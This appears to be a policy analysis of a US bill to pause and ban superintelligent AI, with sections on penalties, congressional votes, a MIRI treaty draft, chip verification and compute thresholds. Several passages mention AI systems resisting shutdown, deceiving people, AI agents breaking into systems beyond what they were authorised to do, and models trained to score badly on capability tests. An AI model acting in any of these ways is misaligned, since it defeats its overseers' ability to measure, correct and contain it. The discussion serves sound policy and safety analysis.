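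The pause has no fixed end date, so its length would depend on how quickly the government could hire. The Department of Homeland Security opened just over three months after the law that created it, but it mostly absorbed existing agencies. A Department of AI would have to recruit experts from the companies it was restraining, or compete with them for staff. Developers would want the department to fill its posts quickly, and a president who disliked the pause could end it early by appointing people who wrote weak rules.

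The Act would stop training but not data centre construction. Developers could spend the pause collecting chips and testing ideas on smaller models, then train a much larger model afterwards. Sanders has called separately for a halt to data centre construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

### Applying the definition before harm occurs

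A summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced three weeks later requires a system to exceed people in most domains. A system that only equals people at many kinds of office work could have met the first definition but not the second.

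Even the narrower definition leaves open whether AI is compared with an average person or the best specialist, and whether the domains include physical tasks such as lifting a box as well as intellectual ones such as proving a theorem. A regulator could settle these questions by publishing a list of tests. Companies would then know what the limit was, but they could also train models to score badly on the tests.

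A harder problem is that developers often can't tell what a model will do until they have trained it. If it turns out to be superintelligent, they have already broken a ban on development.

| Test in the Act | When a developer can know the answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds people in most domains | After training and testing | No agreed human standard |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | After testing, if at all | Nobody can safely run the full test |
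| Has precursor characteristics | After training and testing | Existing models may already have some |
| At least 10²⁵ training operations | Before training | Measures the effort put in, not the danger |

The precursor characteristics seem to solve part of this problem, because a laboratory can test whether a model can hack or resist shutdown long before it could threaten humanity. But existing AI already has some of these characteristics. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and most chatbots can deceive somebody. Casar also wants the ban to stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans, and in November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Unless the Act sets a minimum level for each characteristic, it might ban many models already on the market.

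A ban could also discourage testing, because a company that finds a forbidden ability in its own model creates evidence against itself. To prevent this, the department would have to either run the tests itself, or treat a failure to test as a breach and be lenient with companies that promptly report what they find.

The computing threshold is the only part of the definition that a company can apply in advance. Its engineers know roughly how many operations they are planning because they have to reserve the chips. The Act therefore depends much more on the pause and the charters than on its permanent ban, since punishing a company after it has built a superintelligence would be too late if the sponsors are right about the technology.

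### Twenty years and dissolution

Under Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Employees who didn't make the decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its assets and charter and have to close for good, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* notes that the prison terms resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

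A hypothetical developer worth $500 billion might gain $50 billion by breaking the pause. If conviction always led to dissolution, a 10% chance of conviction would cancel out the gain. With an 80% chance of success at each of the four stages described earlier, the chance of conviction would be 41%, well above that threshold. But if judges and ministers would dissolve a convicted company only one time in 20, the chance of dissolution would fall to about 2% and the expected penalty to about $10 billion, so the developer would still profit from breaking the pause and would do so.

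The history of corporate punishment suggests that officials would hesitate to close a frontier AI developer that broke a ban. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its work for Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Federal prosecutors afterwards relied heavily on settlements that let large companies survive. Closing a frontier developer would also cut off its customers.

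Prison is a more credible threat because it punishes individuals without shutting down the service. Prosecutors would have to show recklessness, which usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it. That would be hard to prove if the risk depended on a model's future abilities, but fairly easy if a training run passed a published threshold for computing operations and the company had recorded how many it used.

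Courts might use the ten-year industry ban most. It is mild enough to impose without much reluctance, yet it would end most research careers. It would also give an engineer a good reason to refuse an illegal instruction. Several people at the leading companies already support the bill, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who told the Associated Press that he was speaking for himself (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Staff like him could be the department's best source of information.

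### The votes in Congress

The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, urged Democrats to put the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda on day one.

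Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so a united Democratic Party would still need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump, who holds the veto until January 2029, has rejected what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models.

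The party is also divided over licensing, federal charters, liability and taxes, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, which predicts that hearings and narrower bills will come first. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI helps to build new AI. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold Sanders and Casar set. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

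The Act therefore has very little chance of becoming law before 2029 unless a serious accident changes Republicans' minds. Chip controls are much more likely to pass. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill, and one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or renting it access to them.

### The lead over China

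Casar says some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Trump has rejected any slowdown because he sees AI as a race with China. In the two-firm example, a penalty that applied only to A left A with nothing and gave B the highest payoff in the table. If B is a hostile state, A may suffer something much worse than lost profit by holding back.

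The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that countries are giving up safety rules in exchange for a lead that doesn't last. By one measure, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that drops its safeguards to gain a few months usually loses that lead soon afterwards and is left without the safeguards. Abiri also thinks deregulation makes the country less secure, by making propaganda tools and help with biological weapons easier to get, and eventually by producing systems that nobody can control, which would be dangerous whichever country built them.

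That is a strong reply to people who oppose every rule because of China, but a weaker defence of a long pause in one country. If China is only months behind, it could overtake American developers within months of their stopping, and Abiri's figures make that more likely. The percentages also come from a ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots, which can miss large differences in harder work such as research.

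The length of the pause matters too. At the end of 2025 the United States had about eight times as many AI chips as China, even counting smuggled chips. After a six-month pause, American developers might be behind on models but would still have most of the computing power they needed to catch up. After five years, they might have lost their lead in both models and computing power. Chinese developers also learn from American models and published research, so they would slow down somewhat too if the Americans stopped.

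The case for a permanent ban on superintelligence in one country relies on the claim that nobody can control such a system, so the country that builds it gains nothing. If that is true, a country that stops first gives up little, but it doesn't prevent a disaster if another country builds it. The sponsors accept this, and their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. They also want to use export controls to keep other countries from building it.

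### A treaty led by the two rivals

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, have drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable until people know how to proceed safely. People could keep using existing models.

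The main limits concern training:

| Operations used | What the agreement would do |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Leave the developer alone |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allow the training under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbid it |
| Above 10²³ in post-training | Forbid it |

Post-training is the later stage in which a developer teaches an existing model new skills or better behaviour. It has a lower limit because a modest amount can make an already strong model much more capable. The overall ceiling is a tenth of the Sanders and Casar threshold.

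Countries would also have to move their chips to places where inspectors can monitor them. This would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would have cost around $500,000 in 2025. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the ceiling. Anyone trying to break the ceiling sooner would therefore need either a much larger cluster or many small ones working together.

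The agreement also forbids some research, mainly work that would make training more efficient or compliance harder to verify. A new way to train one model across many distant sites would do both if it let a developer avoid the large data centres that inspectors check.

States outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage the project or destroy the hardware by force. This goes much further than the Montreal Protocol, which relied on trade restrictions and money. The threat might work against a small country that buys all its chips abroad, but it is hard to believe against China or the United States, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war worse than most AI accidents. If either of them left the coalition, the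 other could do little more than resume its own development.

The MIRI researchers think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will to do so doesn't exist. They also expect progress in AI to make the plan less effective over time.

### What inspectors could check

Rivals that sign a treaty need a way to verify compliance without trusting each other. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips and check what they are being used for, preferably without learning the owner's commercial or military secrets.

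| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | How many exist and who first received them | Feasible now for new chips, poor for those already sold |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | In use, but weak for small sites |
| Inspectors in the building | Whether the declared chips are there | Feasible once countries agree to it |
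| Timed signals to chips | Roughly where each chip is | Early products |
| Devices that watch traffic between chips | Whether they are training a large model | Prototypes and research |
| Security features built into chips | What a chip has computed | Years away at a standard rivals would trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans and hidden sites | Available, but unreliable where the state punishes informers |

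Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine several of these methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, so that a cheat would have to defeat all six. When they wrote, much of the technology did not exist or had not been seriously tested against attack. They also warn that the equipment could help governments abuse their power.

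Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to inspect AI training. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer later gives the inspector a record of the training, and the inspector repeats a few randomly chosen stretches to check whether they lead from one snapshot to the next. A false record is difficult to invent because repeating the training it describes has to reproduce the saved snapshots.

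Random sampling makes declared sites fairly easy to check. If a developer secretly uses 10% of its thousands of chips for forbidden training and an inspector examines 44 chips at random, the chance that the sample includes none of the misused chips is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%.

Undeclared sites are the main problem, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Accounting for 99% of them would be an extraordinarily good result, but it would still leave 220,000 missing. Running together for a year, these could perform almost 3 × 10²⁷ operations, around 280 times the threshold in the Act. They would probably belong to many owners, most of them harmless, but a government that wanted to cheat could collect a good share. Smugglers alone may have brought three times the missing number into China.

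### How the threshold ages

A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. If each chip used as much power as xAI plans for its next chips in Memphis, the cluster would draw about 18 megawatts. Its owner would need a substantial building and a large grid connection, and would have trouble hiding either from a determined intelligence service.

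Training methods keep improving, however, so a later developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency triples every year, the number needed falls to a ninth after two years and an eighty-first after four. The rental costs below assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips for 29 days | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 18 MW | $14 million |
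| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 2 MW | $1.5 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 120 | 220 kW | $170,000 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² | 14 | 25 kW | $19,000 |

After two years the cluster would fit into an ordinary commercial building, and after six it would use about as much electricity as 20 American homes. By then it would fall below the 16-chip limit in the MIRI agreement, and better chips would shrink it further.

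The Act tries to deal with this by letting the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year. To keep covering the same capability, the secretary would have to cut it by two-thirds annually. Two cuts would lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, close to MIRI's ceiling. But each cut would also extend the Act to smaller companies and universities, which are more numerous and harder to watch. If the secretary left the threshold unchanged for two years, a developer could then stay just below it and build a system that would have taken almost 9 × 10²⁵ operations at the start.

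The assumption of tripling fits the best-known historical estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a margin of error from about 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the factor had reached about four a year. At that rate, the cluster needed after two years would have 625 chips.

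Training efficiency may be improving faster now. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year before, though that estimate covers more than training efficiency. If efficiency had sped up by the same amount, it would improve ninefold each year, and the 120-chip cluster would arrive after two years instead of four.

Small clusters may benefit less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested older and newer training methods and found that the largest gains depended on scale. Much of the improvement came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage grew with the amount of computing. Progress for small models was much slower than earlier estimates suggested. If that pattern continues, someone with 120 hidden chips would not get the full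 benefit of methods that a large laboratory developed.

### When enforcement would break down

The 10²⁵ threshold is only a proxy, since the largest developers passed it years ago without building a superintelligence. A ban on the real thing would stop working when the computing needed to build it fell to an amount that someone could hide. Let R be the operations that a superintelligence would take with today's methods, H the operations a cheat could perform in secret, and g the yearly improvement in efficiency. The time left, in years, is

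t = ln(R ÷ H) ÷ ln(g)

Even if inspectors found every cluster larger than 1,000 chips, a developer could cheat by running 1,000 chips for a year, performing about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Nobody knows R, so the table uses two values. The last column assumes that restrictions on research slow the yearly improvement to 1.5.

| Operations needed today | Largest cluster that stays hidden | Years left if efficiency triples | Years left if it grows by half |
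|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,000 chips | 4 | 11 |
| 10²⁸ | 1,000 chips | 6 | 16 |
| 10²⁸ | 100 chips | 8 | 22 |

Improving inspections tenfold, so that they detect clusters of 100 chips, gains about two years if efficiency triples every year, while slowing research gains ten years. The MIRI agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips, even though many scientists would consider the research restrictions its most objectionable part.

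These dates assume that a violator has the best known methods, runs for only a year and needs no experiments first. A real project would waste a lot of computing on failures. But using more computing each time someone runs a model can also make it more capable, and a limit on training doesn't count that computing. The order of magnitude is therefore more useful than the exact year.

### Watching what people think about

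Research is also the hardest thing to verify. A training run needs thousands of chips, but a researcher can test an idea on a few and take it elsewhere from memory. The same experiment may also serve a lawful purpose, such as making an approved model cheaper to run. Inspectors could interview researchers, read internal documents, protect whistleblowers and track where well-known specialists go to work. These measures would help, but none gives inspectors something physical to count, as chips do.

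The ban on biological weapons shows that a state can break a ban and keep an enormous research effort largely hidden for more than fifteen years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's real size only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

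AI research would be easier to monitor in one respect, because the most important work now happens in a handful of companies whose staff know one another and change jobs often. Many of these employees already worry about the technology and might report a breach. But if AI systems do more of the research, a secret project could employ fewer people, and so have fewer potential informers. A restriction on research would therefore be easiest to verify before AI had automated much of it.

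A government could also take the more modest step of forbidding companies to publish or sell more efficient training methods above a certain scale, without trying to find every private experiment. New methods would then spread more slowly to anyone with hidden chips. But the companies would keep the methods and might gain from not having to share them.

### Whether the option is closing

People who want an agreement soon argue that enforcement will never be this easy again. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, and they depend on equipment from a few suppliers in countries allied with the United States. Only a few developers can afford the largest training runs. But China is trying to build its own equipment, chips are spreading to more countries, and each improvement in efficiency makes the chips already sold more useful to anyone violating the agreement. If the world's stock of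 chips tripled, inspectors who missed 1% of it would miss 660,000 H100-equivalents.

A ban may also become harder to pass politically. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres will fight to use them, and their customers and shareholders will support them. Russian ministers found it much harder to return Tashkent after its capture than it would have been to leave the city alone. A government that waits for a forbidden capability to appear will likewise have to take something valuable from people already using it.

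But some enforcement tools are improving. Chips that report their location are only now reaching the market, and a few more years of research could produce monitoring devices that both sides trust. A treaty signed today would have to start with inspectors and incomplete records. Governments should probably begin counting chips and testing the equipment now, since they would need both for a weaker agreement too, and neither commits them to a ban. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which would be a sensible first step.

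### The case against any ban

Many people who study AI think these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of a ban. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise their work around it. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea for policy. They focus instead on how much power people give a system, which they think ordinary security, audits and law can limit. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse than keep the technology in a few hands, partly because they think restricting it fails badly once someone else gets it.

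The arithmetic above supports that last point. If a cheat could get round a ban after six years, the world would need defences by the seventh. The break-ins of 2026 are harder to reconcile with this view, because the agents acted in ways their developers had not authorised. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the break-ins, which seems true of the incidents so far. It is much less certain that these measures would stop a system that is better than its guards at finding flaws in the isolation.

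Delaying AI development can also harm patients. When Ansari called for the pause, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because medical research with AI might save his life. In September, Casar responded to this kind of worry by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hoped for medical breakthroughs. Much medical work uses small specialised models that fall below 10²⁵ operations, but some uses large general models, which a long pause would freeze at their present level. The harm would depend on how many treatments more capable models would have helped to find, which nobody can estimate with any confidence.

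Other critics fear that governments would misuse their enforcement powers. A department that grants charters could favour companies close to the president, who would choose its secretary. The large developers might welcome a charter that new rivals couldn't get. Under an international agreement, the American and Chinese governments would control most of the world's advanced chips and decide who could use them. Either government could be tempted to keep a military project outside the rules. Many people would find it as frightening for only two governments to have the strongest AI as for six companies to have it.

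Some of this danger comes from how a ban is written. Congress could publish every charter decision, let companies that are refused a charter appeal to a court, and apply the same limits to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. An international inspectorate could include countries that have no frontier developer and so no project of their own to protect. These safeguards would slow the system, and the military would strongly resist them. But a rival government would be unlikely to accept a ban that let American agencies continue work that American companies had to stop.
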